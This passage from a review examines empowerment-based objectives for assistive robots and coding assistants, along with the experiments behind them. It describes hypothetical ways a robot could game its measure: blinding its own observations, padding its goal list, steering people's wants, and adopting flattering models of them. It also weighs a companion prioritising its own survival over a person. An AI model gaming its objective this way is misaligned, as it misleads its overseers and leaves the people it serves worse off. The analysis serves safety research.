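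Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the person and the assistant, $a^H_t$ is the person's action at time $t$, and $s^+$ is the state at a random later time, with nearer times more likely. The discount $\gamma$, a number below one, gives later steps less weight. Because the formula adds up future values, it rewards the assistant for actions that empower the person later. The assistant performed far worse when Myers and colleagues made it choose the most empowering action at each step without looking further ahead.

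Effective empowerment is easier to learn than empowerment because an assistant has data on what the person does, but not on everything they might do. Myers and colleagues also argue that effective empowerment directs help towards states the person wants to reach.

For example, a person at a fork who goes left half the time and right the other half has one bit of effective empowerment there. If they always go left, their effective empowerment is zero, although their empowerment is still one bit.

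This focus on actual behaviour weakens the protection that Salge and Polani wanted. A robot that maximises human empowerment would keep a fire exit clear even if the person had never used it, provided the exit was within its horizon. A robot that maximises effective empowerment could park in front of that unused exit without lowering its objective. Like the entropy of the next action, effective empowerment can also be higher in places where people are undecided.

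### A reward from two predictions

Myers and colleagues call their method Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). It relies on contrastive learning, in which a neural network learns to pick the right match out of a batch of candidates. It works as follows:

1. The person and the assistant act together, and the program records the states and both agents' actions.
2. For each recorded moment, the program takes a state that followed some steps later and mixes it with later states from other moments.
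3. One network learns to recognise the true later state from the current state and both agents' actions. Another learns to recognise it without knowing the person's action.
4. The assistant receives the difference between the two networks' scores as its reward.
5. The assistant adjusts its policy to earn more reward, and the process repeats.

With enough training, the difference in step 4 approaches the following quantity, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best:

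$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)}$$

Suppose the person at the fork goes left and right equally often, and this time turns left. The network that receives this choice as input gives the left corridor a probability of 1, while the other gives it 0.5, so the reward is log2(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If boxes block both corridors, the person stays at the fork whatever they try, so both networks make the same prediction and the reward is zero. The assistant can therefore learn to move the boxes without being given the person's destination.

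The method does not need a handwritten model of the person, but the assistant must be able to observe the person's actions, which is easy in a game and harder for a robot with a camera. The assistant learns by trial and error, so the person has to put up with its mistakes. The method also assumes that the person and the assistant perceive the same state. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might raise its score without helping the person.

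### The link to what the person wants

More influence doesn't necessarily help people get what they want. Myers and colleagues prove a connection under three assumptions:

- The person chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the reward they can expect after the action and $\beta$ measures how consistently they choose well.
- The person's possible goals are spread evenly, with no state more likely to be desirable than any other.
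- Given unlimited time, the person can reach every state.

If the discount $\gamma$ is close enough to one, then

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where $J$ is the person's average reward over all the possible goals, on a scale from 0 to 1. Effective empowerment therefore guarantees the person a minimum reward. If $\beta$ is 5 and effective empowerment is 0.25 (in units based on natural logarithms), the average reward is at least 0.27.

 

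Because the guarantee only sets a minimum reward, one assistant can produce more effective empowerment than another and still leave the person with less reward, as long as both stay above their minimums. The assumption that all goals are equally likely is also unrealistic in a home, where people are more likely to want the kettle on the table than in the bath. Ji and colleagues' guarantee about later tasks depended on a similar condition. The assumption that every state stays reachable excludes permanent injury and damage, which a safety principle most needs to cover.

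The proof also changes what the measure means, because over a very long horizon a single step hardly affects where the person ends up, except that it reveals which goal they are pursuing. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* examines this connection in a model where the person has one of a finite number of goals and the robot can't see which.

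### Tests in a simulated kitchen

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR and AvE on the grid with movable blocks. With two blocks, both methods eventually did about equally well, though ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

They then turned to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A network trained to imitate recorded play took the person's role. The table shows average scores in three kitchens, including those of an assistant that tried to infer the person's reward:

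| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR scored highest in every kitchen, but its competitors were weak. The random assistant beat AvE in every kitchen, and reward inference did clearly worse than the random assistant in the Cramped Room and about as well elsewhere. ESR scored 21% to 40% higher than the random assistant. The table doesn't include an assistant trained directly on the game's score, so it doesn't show how close ESR came to providing as much help as possible.

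In the Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant followed the simulated cook's lead. It waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a different pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues tested no real people, so we don't know whether real cooks would appreciate this.

### Teaching a coding assistant where to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) avoids trial and error by training an assistant on existing text. The assistant suggests code while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Suggestions from such assistants often begin well but go on too long and build in a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix.

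Their method, Empower, teaches the assistant to stop before that point:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random place.
2. Give the first part to a language model, without the problem that the program is meant to solve. The model calculates how likely the actual continuation is, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
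4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

In symbols, the length of the continuation is

$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}$$

where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut, $\hat{\pi}$ is the language model's probability and $\eta$ sets the threshold. In the simulations, $\eta$ was 0.32, which requires a total probability of at least 80%. If the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, the running total falls to 0.83 after four tokens and 0.41 after five. The assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer.

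The reasoning is that the entropy of a programmer's next token is an upper bound on its effective empowerment. If the token is easy to predict, the programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant write it, and gets to the next real decision sooner. But an unpredictable token isn't always important. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does. Empower also never measures what the programmer can do after accepting a suggestion, so it is more a stopping rule inspired by empowerment than a method of maximising it.

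The training text came from 4,138 competition problems, each with one attempted solution. A language model wrote the solutions, and Ellis and colleagues didn't check whether they were correct. The same model played the programmer in the simulations, so the assistant had learned from text written by the model it would help.

### Results with simulated and real programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested the assistants on 554 programming problems. The table shows the share of problems solved, with the strongest of the untrained and fine-tuned baselines in the last column:

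| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Trained on the next 20 tokens | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |

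The abstract reports an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. Only one row of the results, in which success rises from 9.7% to 28.2%, comes close to that figure. The gain over training on the next 20 tokens averages about 107% across all six rows. The gain over the best baseline in each row ranges from 10% to 151%, and the smallest is within the margin of error.

Empower still came first in every row, which is reasonable evidence that choosing where to stop works better than a fixed length. But the headline comparison makes its advantage look larger than it is, because with the Llama programmer, training on the next 20 tokens made all three assistants worse than leaving them untrained. The full results also don't include the simulated programmer working alone, so we can't tell how much any of the assistants helped.

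Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained model limited to 20 tokens, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each person worked on one of two short Python problems, for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Fourteen of them (78%) said they would most enjoy using Empower. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's, and they later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from Empower (9.6 per suggestion, compared with 12.9). Eleven found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

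People seem to have preferred an assistant that interrupted less. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the other assistant made about 333, averaging 82. A simpler assistant with equally short and infrequent suggestions might have done as well. Ellis and colleagues also used a much looser threshold than in the simulations, because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. They set $\eta$ to 4, which accepts continuations with a total probability of just over 6%. The study therefore supports stopping early in general, but not the setting used in the simulations.

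### From code to robots

The idea of doing the predictable part and then stopping carries over fairly well to robots. A powered wheelchair could drive itself along a straight corridor and stop at a junction, where its user's next move is harder to predict. Who should have control there is also a question of authority. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) similarly finds that when a robot shares control with a person, the best level of assistance falls as the robot becomes less certain of the person's goal. Its analysis also finds that the best level rises as the surroundings restrict movement more, which Empower does not take into account.

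A programmer can read a coding assistant's suggestion before accepting it and delete it afterwards, but a robot can't undo pouring boiling water at the wrong moment. With a threshold of 80%, an assistant could be wrong one time in five, which is tolerable for suggesting a line of code but not for pouring boiling water. A robot would need a threshold that depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

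Data are also harder to get. A coding assistant receives every keystroke exactly and can use a language model already trained on vast amounts of text. A household robot has to infer people's actions from its sensors, and has few recordings of how a particular person moves around their kitchen. People may also want to do predictable things themselves. Someone recovering from a stroke may button their shirt every morning as practice, and a robot that takes over because it can predict the next button deprives them of that practice.

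These assistants also consider only one person's options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found that this can reduce bystanders' influence.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a different way to pursue a similar aim, in which a physical robot arm infers what its user is trying to do and helps them do it. Eleven of 12 users preferred this assistant to controlling the arm alone and to two other assistants. Users complained that one of the other assistants resisted their commands and that the other kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal. Empowerment is meant to prevent the second problem by not predicting goals, but the experiment suggests that better predictions can also reduce it.

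## Influence and the ability to reach one's goals

Human empowerment includes a person's influence over things irrelevant to their goals, because its definition doesn't refer to goals. A robot can therefore compute it without guessing what the person wants. But the robot can also increase it while making the person less able to reach any of their goals.

### Seven useless toggles

Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jobst Heitzig illustrate this objection with a small worked example in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. A person is in a hall with four rooms and wants to be in a particular one. The hall also has a board with seven toggles that affect nothing else. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip a toggle or wait. A robot that doesn't know which room the person wants can either open the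 rooms and freeze the toggles, or block the rooms and free the toggles.

If the toggles work, either one of the seven flips or nothing changes at each step, so there are eight possible outcomes. Three steps allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. If the rooms are open instead, the person can enter any one of the four at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hall throughout, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises human empowerment will therefore free the toggles and shut the person out of all four rooms.

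These figures are based on whole histories. The 2005 definition uses only the final state but leads to the same choice, with 64 possible board settings (6 bits) compared with five possible positions (2.32 bits).

A longer horizon improved the robot's choices in the earlier cases of the railing and the sleeping person, but here it makes matters worse. Over ten steps, the toggles score 30 bits and the rooms score 5.36. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the toggle board scores higher than the rooms at every horizon if there are more toggles than goals.

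Although the example is artificial, almost any realistic world also contains far more things to influence than goals to reach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, for example, that people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. Ji and colleagues ran into a similar problem when their simulated robot learned tiny movements that a classifier could tell apart but that achieved nothing.

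A designer could respond by leaving the toggles out of the robot's model of what the person perceives. The board would then score zero. But the designer has to know what people might want to decide which details to leave out, so the choice of sensors reintroduces a list of goals.

Another defence, made in the online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, is that empowerment serves nearly all final goals. This is plausible for money, health or an open door, which help people get other things. The toggles do not, yet each adds to channel capacity. The argument therefore supports giving people power in the ordinary sense, but not measuring that power by channel capacity.

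Effective empowerment, which counts only the influence of a person's actual behaviour, does better in this case. Someone who keeps trying to enter the room they want has no influence while the rooms are blocked and 2 bits of influence once they open. But people eventually stop trying to enter blocked rooms. If the person then flips toggles at random, their effective empowerment rises to as much as 9 bits, and a robot that maximises it would again free the toggles.

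The case compares scores only at a single moment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a robot could choose differently if it added up scores over all the states it passes through, which might help.

### Revealing a goal without reaching it

The toggle board fails because nothing that happens there depends on what the person wants. This suggests a measure that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation, the mutual information between the person's goal $G$ and the history $\xi$ that follows from state $s$:

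$$I(G;\xi \mid s)$$

Goal revelation measures how much an observer who doesn't know the person's goal would learn about it, on average, by watching what happens. With four equally likely goals, it can't exceed two bits, and it reaches that limit when the rooms are open, because the room the person enters shows which one they wanted. When only the toggles work, a person trying to enter a room stays in the hall whichever room they want, so goal revelation is zero.

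A robot that maximised goal revelation would therefore open the rooms, but it could also prevent users from getting what they want. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. Each works 90% of the time, and otherwise the machine dispenses nothing. Someone watching the cup learns 0.9 bits about what the person wanted. If the wires are swapped so that each button produces the other drink, coffee shows that the person wanted tea, and tea that they wanted coffee. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, although the person never gets the right drink.

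Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this in general. Goal revelation depends on how easily an observer can tell the outcomes of different goals apart, so swapping the outcomes doesn't change it. Empowerment has the same weakness. A robot that always steps left when a person steps right gives that person as much transfer empowerment as one that copies them.

In practice, most people would soon learn to press the other button. The proof assumes that they carry on as before, so it exaggerates the harm from a simple swap. The assumption is more realistic for a robot with hundreds of responses, or for someone who uses it once. Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan noticed in 2022 that shuffling the keys of an assistive interface leaves a similar measure unchanged. They added a second term to their objective, which assumes that people give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive.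 A measure of whether people get what they want doesn't need that assumption.

### How the measures are related

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the measures always come in the same order:

$$\text{floor from individual power} \le \text{goal revelation} \le \text{effective empowerment} \le \text{empowerment}$$

Individual power, which the following sections define in full, measures how well a person could attain each of many possible goals. The proof has three parts:

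- Effective empowerment can't exceed empowerment, which is its maximum.
- Goal revelation can't exceed effective empowerment, because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions. If those actions make no difference, what happens can't show what the person wanted.
- If people usually attain the goal they pursue, an observer can usually guess the goal by checking which one they attained. A standard result called Fano's inequality converts this success rate into a minimum number of bits of goal revelation. For the correctly wired drinks machine, the minimum is 0.53 bits, and for the swapped one it is zero.

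High individual power guarantees a minimum for all the other measures, but a high value of any other measure doesn't guarantee a minimum for individual power. On the toggle board, empowerment is 9 bits but goal revelation is zero. With the swapped buttons, goal revelation is 0.9 bits but the person attains nothing.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each to find out how often the measures disagree in ordinary cases. In each state, a simulated person had eight actions, each of which led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to produce the one they wanted.

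In all 50,000 states, empowerment was at least as high as goal revelation, which was at least as high as the floor. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of the environments, and goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%.

This level of agreement is well above chance, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it to a coin flip. Picking at random from 50 states would produce a match only 2% of the time. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation had more empowerment than 98% of the states in its environment. This suggests that empowerment is a fair guide to goal revelation when every outcome is something a person might want. But the simulation excluded useless toggles and swapped outcomes by design, and agreement fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes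 grew, so the simulation doesn't show how well the measures would agree in a house.

A language model drafted the paper, derived its results and wrote its code. One author directed the model, and all the authors take responsibility for the paper. The toggle and button cases are simple enough to check by hand.

### A way to monitor a robot in use

Goal revelation may be more useful for checking on a robot than for directing one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a minimum value for it from two averages: how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and how many of the listed goals an episode satisfies, intentionally or not. An operator could calculate both averages from a robot's logs.

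Suppose a household robot's log covers eight goals, and an average episode satisfies one of them. The pursued goal would then be satisfied by chance 12.5% of the time. If people attain it 90% of the time, goal revelation is at least 2.25 bits out of a possible three. If their success rate drops to 50%, the minimum is 0.60 bits, and at 12.5% it is zero. A falling value could alert the operator that people are losing influence over what happens.

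But at a success rate of 0%, the minimum rises again to 0.19 bits, because consistently missing a goal also reveals it. An operator would therefore need to check the success rate too. Calculating it requires knowing what each person was trying to do, and anyone who knew that could learn most of what they need from the success rate alone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn against training a robot on this measurement, because rewarding a system for its score on a measurement corrupts the measurement.

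### From options to capabilities

Economists and philosophers faced a similar problem when they tried to measure freedom. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proposes three plausible axioms for ranking sets of options by the freedom they offer, and shows that anyone who accepts all three must rank the sets by counting the options. Empowerment also counts options when there is no noise, and it has the same flaw of ranking a choice among seven useless toggles above a choice among four rooms.

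The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen suggested taking people's preferences into account as well. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* shows that a ranking that combines freedom and preferences is fully consistent only if the person's preferences already agree with the ranking by freedom. Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing* also surveys approaches that consider several preferences a person might have instead of a single actual one.

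Sen is better known for the capability approach, which holds that the freedom to achieve well-being depends on what people are able to do and to be, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*. A bicycle, for example, adds to someone's capabilities only if they can ride it and have somewhere to go. The same entry describes the approach as a flexible framework, not a precise theory. A robot needs a numerical objective, so Heitzig and Potham defined one based on the same idea in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

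### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham start with a list of goals that a person might have. Each goal is a set of states in which the person has what they wanted, such as all the states in which they are in the kitchen. For each goal $g$, the robot computes the person's goal-attainment capability $C$, the discounted probability that they would reach the goal if they pursued it:

$$C(s,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[C(s',g)] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

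Here $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is slightly less than one, and $C$ is zero if the interaction has ended without the person reaching the goal. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the person can reach the kitchen in three steps with certainty, their capability is 0.97. If they have a 90% chance of getting there in three steps and otherwise never get there, it is 0.87.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals:

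$$\text{individual power}(s)=\log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can choose with certainty among eight goals scores three bits. The parameter $\zeta$, which is greater than one, lowers the score for goals the person can't reach reliably. The robot never tries to find out which goal the person has.

The table compares the measures with $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting. A sum of zero has no finite logarithm, so the table shows it as −∞. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by requiring every state to belong to at least one goal on the list.

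| Situation | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the toggles work | 9.00 | 0 | −∞ |
| The four rooms are open | 3.70 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Two buttons that work 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| The same buttons, swapped | 0.90 | 0.90 | −∞ |
| A choice between two certain outcomes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

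Individual power gives the sensible answer in all these cases. It is also easier to compute over long horizons, because the robot can calculate the capability in one state from the capabilities in the states that follow. However, the robot has to repeat the calculation for every goal.

### Why the formula has this form

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, but the axioms for capability allow many formulas. They require, for example, that capability be zero if the person can't reach the goal, one if they have reached it, and otherwise depend only on the capabilities in the states that could come next. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest formula that meets the conditions.

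Their axioms for individual power are much more restrictive. The argument has four steps:

1. Power depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on what they are, and rises when any of them becomes more attainable. A goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which of them gives the person more power, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Together, these conditions imply that the robot must convert each capability by the same function and add up the results.
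2. Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. The function must therefore curve upwards.
3. Discounting all capabilities by the same factor doesn't change which state gives the person more power. The function must then be a power, $C^\zeta$, with $\zeta$ greater than one.
4. Power adds up across unrelated parts of life. If someone can choose among four rooms and, independently, three drinks, they have 12 combinations. Only a logarithm turns this multiplication into addition (2 bits + 1.58 bits = 3.58 bits).

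The axiom in step 2 deserves more doubt than Heitzig and Potham give it. They justify it by saying that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. This is reasonable, but the axiom also favors helping with goals that are already easy. With $\zeta = 2$, raising a capability from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19 to the sum, while raising one from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. If a robot were helping someone after a stroke, making their already reliable walk to the armchair certain would add about six times as much to the sum as improving their small chance of climbing the stairs by the same amount.

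Step 1 treats all goals on the list as equally important, so losing the ability to whistle counts as much as losing the ability to call for help. A designer could weight the goals, but someone would then have to choose the weights.

Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta = 2$ mainly because it makes the scale symmetrical. With this value, a person who can choose any of $k$ outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits, and one who faces $k$ equally likely outcomes whatever they do has $-\log_2 k$. But the choice of $\zeta$ has large practical effects.

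### How many options to offer

The clearest difference between individual power and empowerment concerns menus. Suppose a robot can offer a person any number $k$ of options, each of which fulfils a different goal. An empowerment maximiser would offer as many as it could. Heitzig and Potham assume instead that people sometimes pick the wrong option, and that they pick the right one with probability

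$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses. If it is zero, they choose at random. Individual power is then $\log_2 k$ plus $\zeta$ times the logarithm of this probability, and it is highest at about

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, this gives 6.4, and comparing whole numbers shows that six options are best:

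| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 12 | 40% | 0.95 bits | 3.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 bits | 5.64 bits |

The empowerment column assumes a person who could choose any option reliably. The result supports the idea that a robot should limit a menu to what people can handle. But with six options, this person would get the wrong one 40% of the time, and many people would prefer a shorter menu.

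At the best value of $k$, even someone with good judgement (a high $\beta$) picks the right option with probability close to $(\zeta-1)/\zeta$, which is one half when $\zeta = 2$. A person with $\beta = 5$ could choose correctly from 16 options about 90% of the time. With $\zeta = 2$, the robot would offer them 147 options, and they would choose wrongly about half the time. For people to choose correctly 90% of the time, a designer would have to set $\zeta$ to about 10, and someone with $\beta = 2$ would then get no choice.

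The model also assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. A robot could make a menu of 50 meals easier to use by sorting them into soups, salads and curries, and it could ask the person to confirm their choice. The figure of six is best understood as an illustration of the trade-off between choice and mistakes.

### One test on a small grid

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested an earlier version of the measure in a grid simulation. A locked door separated a person from a green square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know about the green square, and its list of possible goals contained every open cell on the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the person's way.

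The grid experiment shows that a robot trained on individual power can learn to give useful, multi-step help without knowing what the person wants. It provides little evidence that individual power works better than empowerment, because it didn't include a robot that maximised empowerment. Such a robot would probably have opened the door too, since the person could then reach more cells. The two measures differ most when some outcomes matter to nobody, but on this grid every cell was a possible goal.

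### Who writes the list of goals

Individual power avoids the toggle problem only because "flip the third toggle" isn't on the list of goals. The measure therefore depends heavily on which goals are listed, and small decisions about the list can change what a robot does.

Suppose a robot has time to either repair a coffee machine or clear the front door, and the person can already attain one goal, resting on the sofa. If the designer's list of goals also contains "drink coffee" and "go outside", either job raises the person's power from zero bits to one. If the designer instead lists eight kinds of coffee, repairing the machine raises it to 3.17 bits, while clearing the door still raises it to one. The robot will then repair the machine, although nothing about the person has changed. Heitzig and Potham recognise that such a list can distort the measure when some goals come in more variations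 than others, or are much broader.

One suggestion is to treat every possible continuation of events as a goal, which avoids the need for a separate list. This removes the designer's discretion but brings back the toggle problem. The toggle board allows 585 continuations of zero to three steps, and the open rooms allow 28. Without discounting, individual power is 9.19 bits for the toggles and 4.81 bits for the rooms.

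They also suggest deriving the list from what large language models have learned about human goals in general. The robot would then need no data about what a particular person wants. Such a list would probably cover common goals well, but it could leave out those of someone with an unusual faith, job or disability. The robot would give no weight to a goal that isn't on the list, even if it could easily help the person achieve it.

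The capability approach has the same difficulty. Sen left the framework open, while the philosopher Martha Nussbaum derived a list of central capabilities from the requirements of human dignity, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*. She wants countries to write these capabilities into their constitutions and guarantee them to everyone up to a threshold. People can debate a list like hers in public, but this would be much harder with a robot's list, which could contain thousands of sets of states.

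A robot that can edit its own list of goals can easily inflate a person's score for individual power. Suppose the person can attain each of ten goals with certainty, which gives them 3.32 bits. If the robot replaces each goal with ten slight variants, such as sitting on the sofa at 3:01 or at 3:02, the score rises to 6.64 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot maximising a measure of this kind can game the choice of goals, and they do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself.

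Fixing the list before the robot goes into use would prevent this trick, but it would also leave out goals that people develop later. A robot that learns the person's goals, as in the combined design described earlier, may have an incentive to change those goals. If it gives more weight to goals the person seems to have, it can raise its future score by persuading them to want things that are easy to provide. A robot that gives all possible goals the same fixed weight does not have this incentive.

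### The robot's model of the person

Individual power also depends on predicting what the person would do if they had each of the goals on the list. They don't currently have most of these goals, so the robot can't check the predictions just by watching the person. Empowerment doesn't need these predictions, because it assumes that people can carry out any sequence of actions. This assumption is often false, but the robot can't change it to its own advantage.

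Errors in the prediction can be large. In the menu example, a robot that overestimates $\beta$ as 3 instead of 2 would offer 19 options instead of six. The robot would predict that the person chooses correctly about 53% of the time, but the actual rate would be about 29%. The overestimate also makes the robot's results look better, because it raises the computed power of a six-option menu from 1.09 to 1.94 bits without benefiting the person.

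Heitzig and Potham call this kind of error "wishful thinking" and warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of the world, especially of human behaviour. They want independent researchers to look for such failures.

In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham chose part of the human model for its effects on the robot instead of its accuracy. They assumed that people expect the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but it gives the robot a reason to tell people in advance how it will behave. The 2026 version takes the human model as given, so whoever supplies it has to decide how to balance accuracy against good incentives.

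If a robot's model of how people choose includes the fact that tired or badly informed people choose worse, the robot has a reason to let them rest and to give them information. Human empowerment doesn't provide this reason, because it doesn't increase when the robot helps someone choose well.

Heitzig and Potham don't want a robot to maximise their measure fully, because they expect it to miss important aspects of power. Their robot chooses higher-scoring actions more often, but not always, so small errors in the list of goals or the human model have little effect on its behaviour. Large errors still matter. On the toggle board, for example, if the robot treated every continuation as a goal and chose each option with probability proportional to the number of continuations it allows, it would still block the rooms 95% of the time.

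## Trade-offs between robot and person, and between people

Each measure described so far gives a score to one person or one robot. An action often raises one score and lowers another, so a robot needs a way to decide which matters more. This problem arises even with one robot and one person, because Salge and Polani's proposal uses three scores for that pair.

### Ranking the three kinds of empowerment

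Salge and Polani reject a strict ranking of the three kinds of empowerment, like Asimov's ranking of his laws. If human empowerment came first, transfer empowerment and robot empowerment would decide only between actions that are equally good for the person. Almost any action makes some slight difference to the person, so the other two scores would almost never affect the robot's choice.

Suppose a robot can make room for someone on a landing either by backing against the wall, which leaves the person with 2.320 bits of empowerment, or by rolling down the stairs and breaking, which leaves them with 2.321 bits. If the robot strictly ranks the person's empowerment above its own, it will choose the stairs because of the 0.001-bit difference.

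Ties occur on a small grid without noise. In the earlier laser example, blocking the beam made no difference to a person two cells away from it. But exact ties become rare once positions are continuous or a program estimates the scores from samples. A designer could treat differences below 0.1 bits as ties, but small losses could then add up. Ten decisions that each reduced the person's empowerment by 0.09 bits would all count as ties, even though the total loss would be 0.9 bits.

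### Weighting them

The usual alternative is a weighted sum of human, transfer and robot empowerment:

$$w_H\,\mathfrak{E}^{H} + w_T\,\mathfrak{E}^{T} + w_R\,\mathfrak{E}^{R}$$

The companion in the dungeon game used a sum of this kind. In one scene Salge and Polani describe, two enemies threaten the companion and the player at the same time. The player has more health and can survive a shot. The companion escapes its own death first, then rescues the player, and finally defends itself. This order violates Asimov's ranking, but Salge and Polani think it may be in the player's interest, since losing a life point is better than losing the companion. They add that this holds only if the companion is right that the shot won't do serious damage.

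Weights can produce this behaviour without a special rule. Suppose the companion would lose 2.32 bits of empowerment if it died, and the player would lose 0.2 bits if wounded. If robot empowerment has a tenth of the weight of human empowerment, the companion's death counts as 0.23 bits, which is more than the player would lose, so the companion saves itself first. If the shot would kill the player, who also has 2.32 bits, the companion saves the player.

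The theory gives no reason to set the weight at a tenth, and a weight that works for one robot may not work for another. If an engineer adds an arm and better sensors that raise the companion's empowerment to 24 bits, its death counts as a loss of 2.4 bits, more than the player's death does. The companion would then save itself and let the player die, even though the weights are the same.

The three scores can also overlap. Salge and Polani note that if the person and the robot could both sense everything, human empowerment and transfer empowerment would be identical, so a weighted sum would count the same influence twice. They distinguish the two by giving the person and the robot different sensors in the model. They expect one bit of human empowerment to be worth more than one bit of transfer empowerment, but don't say how much more.

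### A scratch or the loss of every robot

Salge and Polani look for a less arbitrary answer with a thought experiment. A robot must either give one person a minor injury, such as a scratch, or allow the destruction of all the robots on Earth, which are perfectly peaceful. On a strict reading, the Three Laws require it to spare the person. Salge and Polani suggest that some injuries must be so small that inflicting them would be the better choice.

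Their reason is that losing the robots would reduce human empowerment, but only over a long period. Without robots, people would have nothing to carry out their commands, fewer people would be protected from danger, and rebuilding the robots would take a great deal of work. The robots' worth in themselves has little to do with this reasoning.

This argument also makes the strict reading of Asimov look less certain. The First Law also forbids a robot from allowing people to come to harm through inaction. If the robot expects people to suffer without robots, both options break the First Law, and the ranking of the laws doesn't determine which to choose. In both systems, the difficulty comes partly from looking only a short way ahead.

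### Would a longer horizon settle the question?

Salge and Polani conjecture that robot empowerment and transfer empowerment are short-term proxies for human empowerment over a long enough horizon. If so, a robot that maximised only the person's long-term empowerment would also look after itself and respond to the person. It would not need weights to balance the three quantities, because every gain and loss would count towards the same score.

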